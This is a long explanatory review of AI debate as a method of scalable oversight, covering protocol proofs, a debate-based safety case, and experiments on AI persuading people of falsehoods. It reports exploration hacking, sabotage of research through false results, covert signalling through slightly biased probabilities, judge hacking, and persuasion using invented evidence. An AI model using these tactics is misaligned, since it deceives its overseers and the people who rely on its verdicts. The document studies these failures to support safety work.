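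In theory, an honest Alice never loses, so a single loss shows that she is dishonest. A fallible judge weakens this test. If the judge rules wrongly in 1% of debates at random, an honest Alice has an 85% chance of losing at least one of 190. The developer would have to compare loss rates instead, and it takes many more debates to tell an honest Alice's 1% from a dishonest one's rate, which could be as little as 2.5%.

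Li and colleagues also prove that no rules of this kind can do much better. Suppose a checker can see Alice's whole tree of subclaims and ask m questions about human judgement, with an honest Bob helping. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the checker's ability to tell a true claim from a false one after d rounds is at most m/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, being right 90% of the time takes at least 52 questions, including Bob's predictions of what people would say. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement in this case, but the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 subclaims.

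This lower bound holds when human judgement is modelled as a black box that answers questions one at a time. To beat it, researchers would have to use some knowledge of how people judge, so that a few answers reveal something about the rest. Interactive proofs gain their power similarly, by using the code of the computation they check, but human judgement has no code that anyone can read. Li and colleagues also wonder whether better rules could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

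### Whether random checks need an opponent

Under these rules, Bob has to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion, do a calculation and pick a subclaim at random, which a simple program could do. He doesn't have to know which subclaim is false. In the original proposal, Bob searched for the flaw the judge had overlooked. Here, any argument the judge could not have found comes from Alice, who has to search for one that can survive random checks.

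In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove the opponent. They object that debate relies on two AI systems having equal abilities and on one of them being truthful. In their proofs, a single AI system carries out a computation that depends on many human judgements, and the judge verifies the result by checking a few of those judgements. In one version, the system first sends a checksum, a short summary that limits how much it can change its answers after the judge asks to see some of them.

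This method works if the result would stay the same even if a small fraction ε of the answers were wrong. The judge then needs a number of checks proportional to 1/ε, at least in the version that assumes a cheating system has limited computing power. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no such method works for every computation. If the result depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check them all.

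Chen and colleagues have another method for cases where a low-degree polynomial describes the black box. The judge then has to consult the black box only once, because each value of a polynomial constrains the others. A database can be put in this form. They see the method as a first step towards handling anything a simple machine-learning model could learn. Nobody has shown that human judgement has such a structure.

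Chen and colleagues' approach requires the whole computation to be specified in advance, whereas in a debate Alice can build her argument as she goes. Still, when an argument is sturdy, random checks can do much of the error-finding that proponents of debate expected of an opponent. An opponent adds most when he can find errors more often than chance. In doubly-efficient debate, he does this by reading everything. Under the rules of Li and colleagues, Bob can pick the false subclaim directly if he recognises it, so the 1 in 64 chance is only the minimum.

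### Which true arguments the rules exclude

If an argument needs every step to be right, ρ equals the number of steps, and random checks save nothing. In the debate about counting primes, for example, Alice's total is right only if her counts for both halves are right, so ρ is 2. After 20 rounds of halving, a Bob who picks at random has about one chance in a million of reaching a single false count, no better than picking a number below one million at the start.

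Alice can sometimes save a fragile argument by claiming less. The charity's exact total of £1,204,300 depends on every receipt. Suppose she claims only that she hasn't overstated it by more than £100,000. If that is false, the entries she inflated must total more than £100,000. If Bob picks a receipt with probability proportional to the amount she entered for it, he has at least an 8% chance of choosing an inflated one.

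Some important claims can't be weakened in this way. A program is secure only if none of its functions has an exploitable flaw. Alice can show that it is insecure by finding one such flaw, so ρ is 1 and the rules work well. But to show that it is secure, she may have to defend a claim about every function. If there are 1,000 functions and she has no sturdier argument, ρ is 1,000 and she loses, even if the program is secure. Legal claims that depend on several conditions, and safety arguments for machines in which any part could fail, have the same structure.

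Li and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that people should distrust a conclusion that rests on many vague judgements and would fail if any of them were wrong. This is a good reason when the judgements are vague, because small doubts add up over a long chain. But if each of 60 independent steps is 99.99% certain, the whole chain is 99.4% certain, and a careful judge would be right to trust it. The restriction depends only on the argument's structure, so it excludes reliable chains along with doubtful ones.

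Doubly-efficient debate can handle a fragile chain if Alice can write it out in full and people would all give the same answer about each step. When their answers vary, it has the same difficulty. The number of human judgements grows with K², and K can be as large as n for a chain of n steps. When K is that large, checking every step would take fewer judgements.

Chen and colleagues suggest making a computation more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This reduces random mistakes by the judges, but it doesn't make a chain of steps less fragile. If 11 people answer a question about each of 100 steps, changing six of the 1,100 answers, all on the same step, would still overturn the conclusion.

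Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most questions fall into two groups. A proof checker like Lean could handle exact arguments, such as mathematical proofs, and debate could handle conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This would recover much of what the rules exclude. Arguments that are both fragile and informal remain hard. In a security review, one missed flaw can matter as much as one false step in a proof, but people still have to judge what an attacker might do.

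### What else a safety case would need

Developers write a safety case to explain, with evidence, why a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show besides good debate rules. They imagine an AI company using its own system for research. The system might sabotage that work, for example by reporting false results. It runs in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, does one to two weeks of human work, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre.

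The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the debaters to play close to their best.
2. When they do, their answers are wrong in only a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small in use, because training continues.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The sketch relied on prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues had not yet published. The later protocol supports the second claim more strongly but leaves most of the other gaps open. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) based one of its research agendas on those gaps.

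The first claim could fail because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training never reinforces it. For example, both debaters might hold back a good counterargument they want to hide. Their rewards would level off, making training appear finished. The developer therefore needs evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards. The developer could keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's reward hardly falls, Bob probably had no strong reply left to discover. The developer could also generate many candidate arguments with a trusted model and see how much better the best ones do. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to turn such tests into a guarantee. They are also unsure whether ordinary training could find the best strategies in a realistic amount of time, even if the models cooperated.

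For the second claim, debate rules can show at most that a short debate reaches the same answer as an exhaustive one, in which people judge every branch of the argument. The exhaustive debate could still be wrong, for example if Alice uses a word in different senses in different subclaims, as the human debater did with "the iceberg". Cross-examination guards against this, but prover-estimator debate does not. Some truths may also have no step-by-step argument behind them. A good researcher's sense of which project will succeed is an example, and the imagined system would often need that kind of judgement.

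The third and fourth claims limit where a developer could use the system. Continued training can correct a model that starts to behave differently, but only after it has made some mistakes. Those mistakes are tolerable if sabotage takes many bad actions, but the argument fails if a single action could cause a disaster. The developer would also hold several debates about whether a paper contains false claims, and would use the paper only if it passed them all. A paper that misled readers without saying anything false might still pass.

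Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest conditions to meet. Random mistakes should average out over many debates, but training would teach the debaters to exploit any mistake that people make consistently. A developer could look for such mistakes by holding trial debates in mathematics, where the answers are known, but people may make different mistakes on questions that nobody can verify. An AI model would probably replace the human judges for most of the training, so the developer would also have to show that the model predicts their answers accurately. Buhl and colleagues suggest that future rules could let debaters block questions where they expect people to be biased. They conclude that the overall argument is "not strong with current techniques".

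## Why the winning argument need not be the correct one

Every protocol described so far ends with a human judgement, and its guarantees assume that debaters can't exploit mistakes in that judgement. But training rewards debaters for convincing the judge, which they can do whether or not their conclusion is true. How convincing an argument is depends on the judge, so a statistical trick that supports a false conclusion may fool a lawyer but not a statistician. Good reasons persuade people more often than bad ones do, so convincing arguments usually have true conclusions, but this can stop being the case when debaters search for the most convincing arguments.

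### How search changes a judge's accuracy

In this example with invented numbers, each argument has a score for how convincing a particular judge finds it. Scores on each side follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 1 for the true side and 0 for the false side, so true-side arguments are more convincing on average, but the two sides' scores overlap.

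Suppose a lone advocate argues for the false answer, and the judge accepts any argument that scores above 2. A random argument passes about 2.3% of the time. If the advocate generates 100 arguments and presents the highest-scoring one, it passes with probability 1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. This increase comes entirely from selection, because the judge's threshold and the average quality of the arguments stay the same.

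Now suppose each side has an advocate. Both advocates generate the same number of arguments and present their best one, and the judge sides with the argument that scores higher.

| Arguments each advocate generates | Lone advocate wins with a false answer | Truth wins a debate, equal spreads | Truth wins a debate, false-side spread of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 76% | 71% |
| 10 | 21% | 89% | 60% |
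| 100 | 90% | 95% | 38% |

When both sides' arguments have the same spread in scores, searching through more arguments helps the true side win. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for both sides, and the mean is 1 for the true side and 0 for the false side. The best of 100 arguments is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the true side's best scores about 3.5 and the false side's about 2.5. The gap is still 1, but the best of 100 varies much less from debate to debate than a single argument does, so the true side wins more often.

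If false arguments vary more, the same search favors the false side. With a spread of 1.5, the false side's best argument scores about 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.8, which beats the true side's 3.5. The two sides are even when each generates around 30 arguments, and beyond that, more search makes the verdicts worse. An experimenter who tested only debaters that present their first idea would see the true side win 71% of the time and might wrongly conclude that the method was safe to scale up.

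False arguments could vary more in persuasiveness than true ones because a dishonest debater can use distortions and inventions as well as facts. Most inventions will be unconvincing, but a debater who searches through many needs to find only one that convinces the judge. However, an invention has to fit everything the judge can check, so very persuasive ones might be rare. Only experiments that measure how well AI systems persuade people can show which effect is larger, and the answer may differ between judges and topics.

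Both sides also have to search equally hard for arguments. If the two sides' arguments vary equally in persuasiveness, but the false side presents the best of 100 and the true side presents the first it finds, the true side wins only about 8% of the time.

An opposing debater helps the judge only if the best argument for the correct answer is more persuasive than the best argument for the wrong one. It is not enough for this to be true of typical arguments.

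### Whether a lie is easier to refute than to tell

The example leaves out replies. In a debate, Bob can attack Alice's argument before the judge decides. Irving and colleagues based their 2018 proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so they expect replies to lower the scores of false arguments more than those of true ones.

CeSIA's *Debate*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, gives two reasons to expect honest debaters to have an advantage. Spotting a flaw in a false argument should be easier than constructing a convincing one. A liar also has to keep an invented story consistent while the opponent asks about its details, whereas an honest debater can just describe the facts.

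A reply to a flawed argument works only if the opponent can find the flaw, the opponent has room to explain it, and the judge can follow the explanation. With obfuscated arguments, the opponent can't find the flaw. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater found the flaw, a switch of meaning, but didn't have enough space to explain it.

Replies that slightly weaken every false argument may still not be enough. Suppose the false side has a spread of 1.5, and a reply takes one point off every false argument and nothing off any true one. With 100 arguments on each side, the true side now wins about 84% of debates instead of 38%. With 10,000, it wins only about 58%, because more search finds more convincing false arguments while the penalty stays at one point. To protect a judge from heavily trained debaters, replies would have to weaken the most convincing false arguments the most, but training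 favours false arguments that survive replies.

### How true statements can lose a debate

Even if debaters could not lie, the wrong answer could still win. Kovařík and Carey show this with a simple model called feature debate, in which debaters can state only facts. The world is a list of features, w₁, w₂ and so on, each a number between 0 and 1. The correct answer to the question is the value of some function f(w), also between 0 and 1. Both debaters know every feature. They give answers a₁ and a₂, then take turns revealing N features each.

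The judge in this model is better than any real one. It starts with accurate probabilities for every possible world and updates them correctly on each revealed feature, ending with an expected value f̂. The first debater's payoff is

|f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|,

and the second debater's payoff is the negative of this. A debater gains by giving an answer closer than the opponent's to what the judge will end up believing. The true value f(w) does not appear in the formula, so it affects the payoffs only through the evidence that the debaters reveal.

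Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play always leads to the right answer. In a feature debate, the answer depends on features of the world, and each debater can reveal up to N of them. Such a debate is truth-promoting when the answer depends on no more than N features, because either debater can then reveal everything relevant. If the answer depends on even one more feature, the winning answer can be wrong by as much as the scale allows.

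Unfair questions put the burden of proof on one side. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all ten of its supports are sound. The judge initially thinks each support is as likely to be cracked as sound, and each debater can reveal five facts. In reality, all ten are sound. Alice says the bridge is safe and shows the judge five sound supports. Bob says it is unsafe and reveals five facts about the paint. The judge calculates that the other five supports have a 1 in 32 chance of all being sound, or about 3%, and sides with Bob. If the debaters could answer with any probability, both would do best to say 3%.

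In **unstable debates**, the side that seems right keeps changing until the end. Kovařík and Carey's example is a function that depends on whether an odd or even number of features equal 1, so each feature that equals 1 reverses the answer. A disputed inheritance could work the same way if a will leaves a house to a son, a later document gives it to a daughter, and each further document reverses the one before. The judge knows of ten places where another document might turn up but gives each only a 1% chance, so the judge is always at least 90% sure that the latest document settles the matter and changes sides each time a new one appears. If there are more documents than the debaters have time to produce, whoever speaks last can win.

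**Distracting evidence** lets a debater stall. Suppose Alice argues correctly that a drug works, and Bob truthfully reveals that one hospital lost its trial records. This looks fatal to her argument. The hospital recovered the records from a backup, but Alice has to use a turn to say so. If each problem instead takes three turns to explain away and Alice has ten, Bob needs only four problems to leave one unanswered.

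The judge's one mistake in these examples is to treat the evidence as if nobody had chosen it. Kovařík and Carey include this mistake deliberately to keep the model simple. If one of the bridge's supports had been cracked, Bob could have won at once by showing it to the judge. His decision to talk about paint instead is strong evidence that he had no crack to show, and a judge who took this into account would side with Alice.

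The debaters could make broad claims as well as reveal single facts. Alice could claim that all ten supports are sound and challenge Bob to name a cracked one, or claim that she has listed every document about the house and challenge him to produce another. Kovařík and Carey think such claims are critical to debate's success. But obfuscated arguments show that Bob might not find a counterexample even when one exists.

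Kovařík and Carey also suggest detecting a failing debate by checking how much the result depends on who speaks last. If reversing the order changes the judge's final belief by δ, at least one of the answers that optimal debaters might give is wrong by δ/2 or more. But a small change doesn't show that the answers are right. In the bridge debate, the judge ends at 3% whoever speaks last, although the right answer is 100%.

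Debate does better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of buying a car. Each argument then multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed factor, whatever else the judge has heard. The order of speaking stops mattering, and each debater starts with the strongest argument available. But a short debate can still favour the wrong side if that side has the strongest few arguments, even when the evidence as a whole supports the truth. Suppose the judge begins with even odds. The true side has 20 arguments that each double the odds in its favour, and the false side has three that each multiply the odds by eight. After three rounds, the odds are 64 to 1 against the truth. The false side has then run out of arguments, and after 20 rounds the odds are 2,048 to 1 in favour of the truth.

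A short debate can also be good enough if the most important considerations come out early. In another version of the model, each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature matters at most half as much as the one before it. The reasoning in Kovařík and Carey's proof implies that ten rounds are enough to bring the answer within 19% of the range of possible answers, and 55 rounds within 1%. To rely on this result, a developer would need to know that importance falls off this quickly, and for most questions about policy or medicine, nobody knows that in advance.

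These results assume the judge's starting probabilities are accurate. Kovařík and Carey warn that with a biased judge, failures that are rare in their model might become normal. Debaters might also use tactics the model leaves out, such as finding a "bug" in the judge's reasoning, offering a bribe or making a threat. A threat the judge believes can work even if the debater could never carry it out. The judge could hold a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but that question may be harder to decide than the original one.

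### Winning with the right answer and a hidden aim

A judge can reach the correct verdict and still be misled about something else. Suppose the question is whether a drug lowers blood pressure. It does, and Alice could show this with any of a dozen trials. She chooses the three in which a rival drug did badly, although the rival did well in the other nine. The judge correctly decides that the first drug works, but also forms a low opinion of the rival. Bob gains nothing by objecting, because the rival drug has no bearing on who wins the debate.

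Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give a formal account of this freedom. Let Φ be 1 if the debater wins and 0 if not, and let Ψ measure how well the debate serves some hidden aim. The debater chooses a strategy that maximises the average of

Φ + λΨ, while keeping its chance of winning at or above γ.

Here λ is the weight the debater gives to its hidden aim, and γ is the lowest chance of winning that still counts as doing its job. The problem remains even if there is a proof that honesty wins, because there may be many honest ways to win and the debater can pick whichever suits its hidden aim.

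Holland and colleagues apply this to doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice reports a probability at each step and the judge accepts small errors. Suppose Alice wants to send the judge a hidden yes or no about an unrelated matter. She can make every probability slightly too high to signal yes, or slightly too low to signal no. If the changes are small enough, they don't affect who wins. The information in the transcript about the hidden answer grows in proportion to the number of rounds and the square of the change size, until the transcript reveals the answer completely.

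The calculation measures how much the transcript reveals about a side question, not whether a judge would notice the signal or come to believe anything false, so it is only indirect evidence for the drug example. The leak can also be very slow. Suppose the judge sees only yes-or-no outcomes drawn with Alice's probabilities, and Alice reports 75.1% or 74.9% where the right figure is 75%. An observer would need about 750,000 rounds to tell with 98% confidence which she was using. Debates in ordinary language give a debater much more room to signal through the choice, order and wording of examples, and nobody has a numerical tolerance for those.

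As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have the cross-examiner check several rounds together to see whether Alice's errors keep leaning the same way. Fewer kinds of lasting bias then go unnoticed, but the check gives the judge more work and addresses only this way of leaking information. Bob could apply a similar check to the drug debate by asking whether Alice's three trials are typical of the twelve, but the rules would have to reward him for asking.

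### Judges who stay undecided

A judge can report a probability instead of picking a winner, as Bowman (2023) proposed in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about research at New York University and Anthropic. Under this proposal, judges stay at 50-50 unless the evidence gives them a fully satisfactory reason to move, even if one debater was clearer, more cooperative and answered every point. The debaters' rewards depend on the judge's confidence, so a verdict of 75% brings one debater a small gain and the other a small loss. Bowman is willing to let many debates end without an answer, as long as the answers judges do give are reliable.

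Bowman's judges still hear both sides. With only one advocate, even one held to the same high standard, the judge would have to spot every gap in the case without help. Bowman did not want to depend on human reasoning being that reliable.

This rule would help with the bridge. A judge who had seen five sound supports out of ten would stay undecided instead of siding with Bob. But Alice would earn nothing for her correct answer, and Bob, like any debater with a weak case, could avoid losing by keeping the judge confused. A draw is safer than a wrong verdict, but the developer learns nothing from the debate and has no reward to train on.

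A stricter standard also gives a judge only limited protection. In the numerical example with equal spreads, suppose the judge raises the threshold for accepting a lone advocate's argument from 2 to 4. With the best of 100 arguments, an advocate for the false answer now succeeds 0.3% of the time instead of 90%, and an advocate for the true answer succeeds 13% of the time instead of almost always. The judge accepts far fewer arguments, but nearly all of them are for the true answer. If false arguments have a spread of 1.5, however, the false advocate passes the higher threshold 32% of the time and the true one still only 13%, so most of the arguments the judge accepts are for the false answer.

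Bowman's team tried the approach in the debates about science-fiction stories, with students coming in for several hours a week over several months. Judges still reached a confident wrong verdict on 6% or 7% of the questions, and Bowman saw no easy way to reduce that. Any caution judges learn would also have to carry over to new subjects, because the plan is to train them on questions with known answers and then have them judge much harder and stranger ones. Bowman called this transfer a big open question.

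Bowman named two limits that more practice might not remove. The simplest argument for the right answer may sometimes be too complex for any human judge, so the judge would always stay undecided. Judges may also have blind spots, where they keep making the same mistake on some kinds of argument or question however often someone corrects them. A judge with a blind spot feels sure, so an instruction to stay undecided when unsure does not help. Bowman thought that research on blind spots had not fit clearly into any established field, so there was little evidence about how serious they are.

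### Juries

Judge hacking means winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors. A jury makes this harder because the debater can't rely on one person's quirks. CeSIA suggests that if enough people vote on each argument, the number of false claims they accept could fall to zero.

Taking a majority vote among jurors works when they make independent mistakes and most of them are right. If each juror has a 30% chance of being wrong, a majority of 11 is wrong only about 8% of the time. But a debater trained against juries will look for arguments that mislead most people. If an argument fools 60% of the population, a majority of 11 independent jurors will accept it 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 will accept it 98% of the time. The larger jury does worse because its majority is more likely to match the population's.

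The developer could instead require the jury to be unanimous. An argument that fools 60% of people would then convince an 11-person jury only 0.4% of the time. But a sound argument that convinces 90% of people would succeed only 31% of the time, so the jury would leave most questions open. As with a single cautious judge, the developer gives up some correct answers to avoid wrong ones.

Jurors with different training and backgrounds would be less likely to share a blind spot. Jurors that are copies of one AI model would probably share nearly all of their blind spots. Experiments with real juries are needed to measure how far people's errors overlap.

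Whether such remedies will be enough depends partly on how capable the debaters become. CeSIA expects debate to be most useful while AI systems are becoming more capable but are not yet vastly superior to people. Once their abilities begin to exceed people's, it expects debate alone to become less promising and developers to need stronger methods. Researchers disagree about how hard that later stage will be. In August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, discussed scalable oversight at the ILIAD III conference with Irving, by then chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky said that superalignment, the task of aligning AI systems far more capable than people, is probably beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. A proof that truth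 wins under some set of debate rules would not refute Yudkowsky's claim about institutions, because people would still have to choose those rules, train the debaters properly and act on the verdicts.

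## How well AI persuades people of falsehoods

The numbers for the lone advocate in the example above were made up, but several research groups have measured what happens when an AI system argues to a person and nobody argues back. These experiments, which resemble consultancy more than debate, give some idea of how strong a false case a judge may face, and of whether false cases are less persuasive than true ones even before anyone rebuts them.

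### Arguments for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 then discussed the theory by text with an AI model, which argued for or against it. In three of the experiments, the researchers allowed the model to invent evidence for either side. Automated fact-checking rated 91% of the theories false, so arguing for one nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

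| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to say only true things | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
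| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

The average results show no consistent advantage for the truth unless the model had to be truthful. GPT-4o's usual safeguards made little difference. But GPT-5.2, which Costello and colleagues also tested, usually argued against the theory even when told to argue for it, and belief in it fell by 14 points.

Large changes of mind were more common when GPT-4o without safeguards argued for the truth. When it argued against a false theory, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for one. This difference would help a judge who follows Bowman's rule of staying undecided by default. It would help less if the judge had to pick a side, because a small shift is enough to change the choice of someone who starts near the middle.

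Participants' impressions of the arguments did not protect them from being misled. They rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5) and as containing more that was new to them. They were more careful about what they would say in public. The share who would post in support of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it, but rose by no more than about 9 points with any model after they heard the case for it. A judge who has to defend a verdict publicly might be similarly careful, but the experiment did not test this.

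When GPT-4o argued for a theory, telling it to use only accurate arguments cut its effect by roughly two thirds. Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which it didn't argue its assigned side, often because it began listing facts and ended up arguing the other way. When it did argue its side, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect. It persuaded people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which is how debaters win with true statements in Kovařík and Carey's model. A truthfulness rule helps, but it doesn't stop a debater from misleading the judge. A debater in training might also be rewarded for breaking the rule, which GPT-4o was not.

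The AI came closest to facing an opponent at the end, when participants who had heard the case for a theory read a notice that the AI might have used false information, and then a second AI rebutted its claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour went from 49% to 99% after the first conversation and to 10% after the second. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against a theory also had a corrective conversation, but the effect of the first conversation persisted.

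These results suggest that a good rebuttal can undo a false case without damaging a true one. But the second AI had advantages that a debater would lack. It could read the first AI's instructions, the participant already knew that the first AI might have lied, and the first AI couldn't reply. The second AI could also draw on existing rebuttals, because the conspiracy theories were well known.

### More information, delivered faster

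*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the conversations were about UK policies. On a scale of 0 to 100, AI moved opinions about 13 points further than a neutral conversation did. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points further, professional canvassers 6.9 and ordinary members of the public 4.7. The debaters had chosen the policies, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a separate test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by 21p, and professional fundraisers by 7p.

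The human debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The researchers gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still finished 4.1 points behind the AI. But when the researchers made the AI take about 92 seconds to write about 55 words, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The researchers changed length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

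The limits also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made in each conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

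Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade better, and each has a different consequence for debate:

- **Each claim may add a little weight.** A limit on length would then weaken a false case directly.
- **A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person.** This is a form of search over arguments, carried out in front of the listener. A debater with a word limit could do the search beforehand and present only the argument most likely to work.
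- **People may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.** Judges could perhaps learn not to.

Selecting AI replies for persuasiveness can make them less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 people in the UK and checked the accuracy of 466,769 AI claims. They trained a model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, generated at least 12 candidates for each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is best-of-N selection with a predictor in place of the judge. It made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.2 percentage points. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points in persuasiveness, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for selection to make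 much difference.

Other ways of raising persuasiveness reduced accuracy more. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o used this strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

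The falsehoods may have been a by-product of producing so many claims. Telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, though this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims also showed no extra persuasive effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. If the falsehoods were a by-product, rewarding a debater for persuasion would make it careless with facts even if lying brought no particular advantage.

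The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues also found that tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. The models therefore persuaded people mostly with arguments that work on people in general, and a larger jury gives little protection against such arguments.

A judge can read a finished transcript without time pressure. Limiting length is harder to get right. The constrained AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion, so short messages aren't enough to protect a judge. A length limit also restricts the honest debater, who already had too little space in the iceberg debate.

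### Questions with a right answer

Most of these policy questions have no agreed answer, so the studies can measure whether individual claims are accurate but not whether people ended up believing something false. The participants also weren't paid for accuracy. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, addressed both problems by paying people for correct answers to a quiz. On each two-option question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random, and the quiz takers knew that their partner might not be helpful.

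People answered 70.2% of questions correctly on their own, 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Paying people did not prevent the drop in accuracy when Claude argued for the wrong answer. If Claude argued for each side equally often, accuracy would average about 69%, so people would do no better with such an adviser than without one.

Whether the true or the false case was more persuasive depends on the measure. The false case changed more answers, lowering accuracy by 15 points, and the true case raised it by 12. But people working alone got only about 30% of questions wrong, so the true case had fewer answers to correct. It corrected roughly two in five of the answers that would have been wrong, while the false case made wrong roughly one in five of those that would have been right.

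Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found a possible explanation in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* An AI argued against participants' answers to questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. In the first experiment, on the questions participants were least sure about, the AI persuaded them 82% of the time when it was wrong and 76% when it was right, a difference that could easily be chance. But the first question participants discussed was one they felt very sure about, and on that question the AI persuaded them 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong, with the first two experiments combined. People may need some knowledge of a subject before a true argument sounds better to them than a false one. This would be a problem for debate, because a judge who needs help from debaters will often lack that knowledge.

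AI persuaded some people to abandon correct answers even when they were very confident in them. In a third experiment, Jones and colleagues picked the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. After a conversation with an AI arguing for the wrong answer, 42% of participants changed their minds. When the AI only stated the wrong answer without arguing for it, 17% did. Most of the effect therefore came from the conversation rather than from deference to a machine.

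People learned to distrust a bad adviser only when someone told them the correct answer after each question. With this feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61% of people on the fifth question, while one that had always been right persuaded 95%. Without feedback, the figures were 89% and 90%. A debate judge usually wouldn't get this feedback.

### The missing opponent

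In all of these experiments, people had to think of objections themselves, and they may be less inclined to do so when talking to AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which everyone chatted with an AI, but some believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in disputing it.

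In a debate, a second AI raises the objections. If both debaters can produce 37 checkable claims, neither has an advantage in volume, and each can point out claims the other has invented. But an invented statistic may take much longer to refute than to state. Measurements of a lone persuader therefore can't establish how often a false case would still persuade a judge after a reply, though they do show that judges can't be expected to notice false claims without hearing a reply.

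### Persuasion outside the laboratory

AI seems to have much less influence in everyday life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people. Some used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, which had little effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive as other experiments suggest, its effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks real influence may be harder to achieve.

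The main obstacle to AI persuasion may be attention. The policy conversations in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people choose to spend that long discussing policy with a chatbot. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later.

Neither limit is much reason to worry less about debate. A judge has agreed to read the arguments closely, as the paid participants did, and gives a verdict straight away. If a false argument wins, training rewards the debater that made it, even if the judge stops believing it a month later.

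## What human judges gain from hearing a debate

An AI arguing unopposed can talk people out of correct answers. In experiments with human judges, how well an opponent prevents this depends heavily on what the judges can see besides the debaters' words.

### Short debates about a story the judge could open

The first experiments used the QuALITY reading questions and gave judges limited time with the story. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories. Each writer defended one of two answers in at most 500 characters, with one to three supporting quotations. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 50 cents if it was wrong and 10 cents if it was right.

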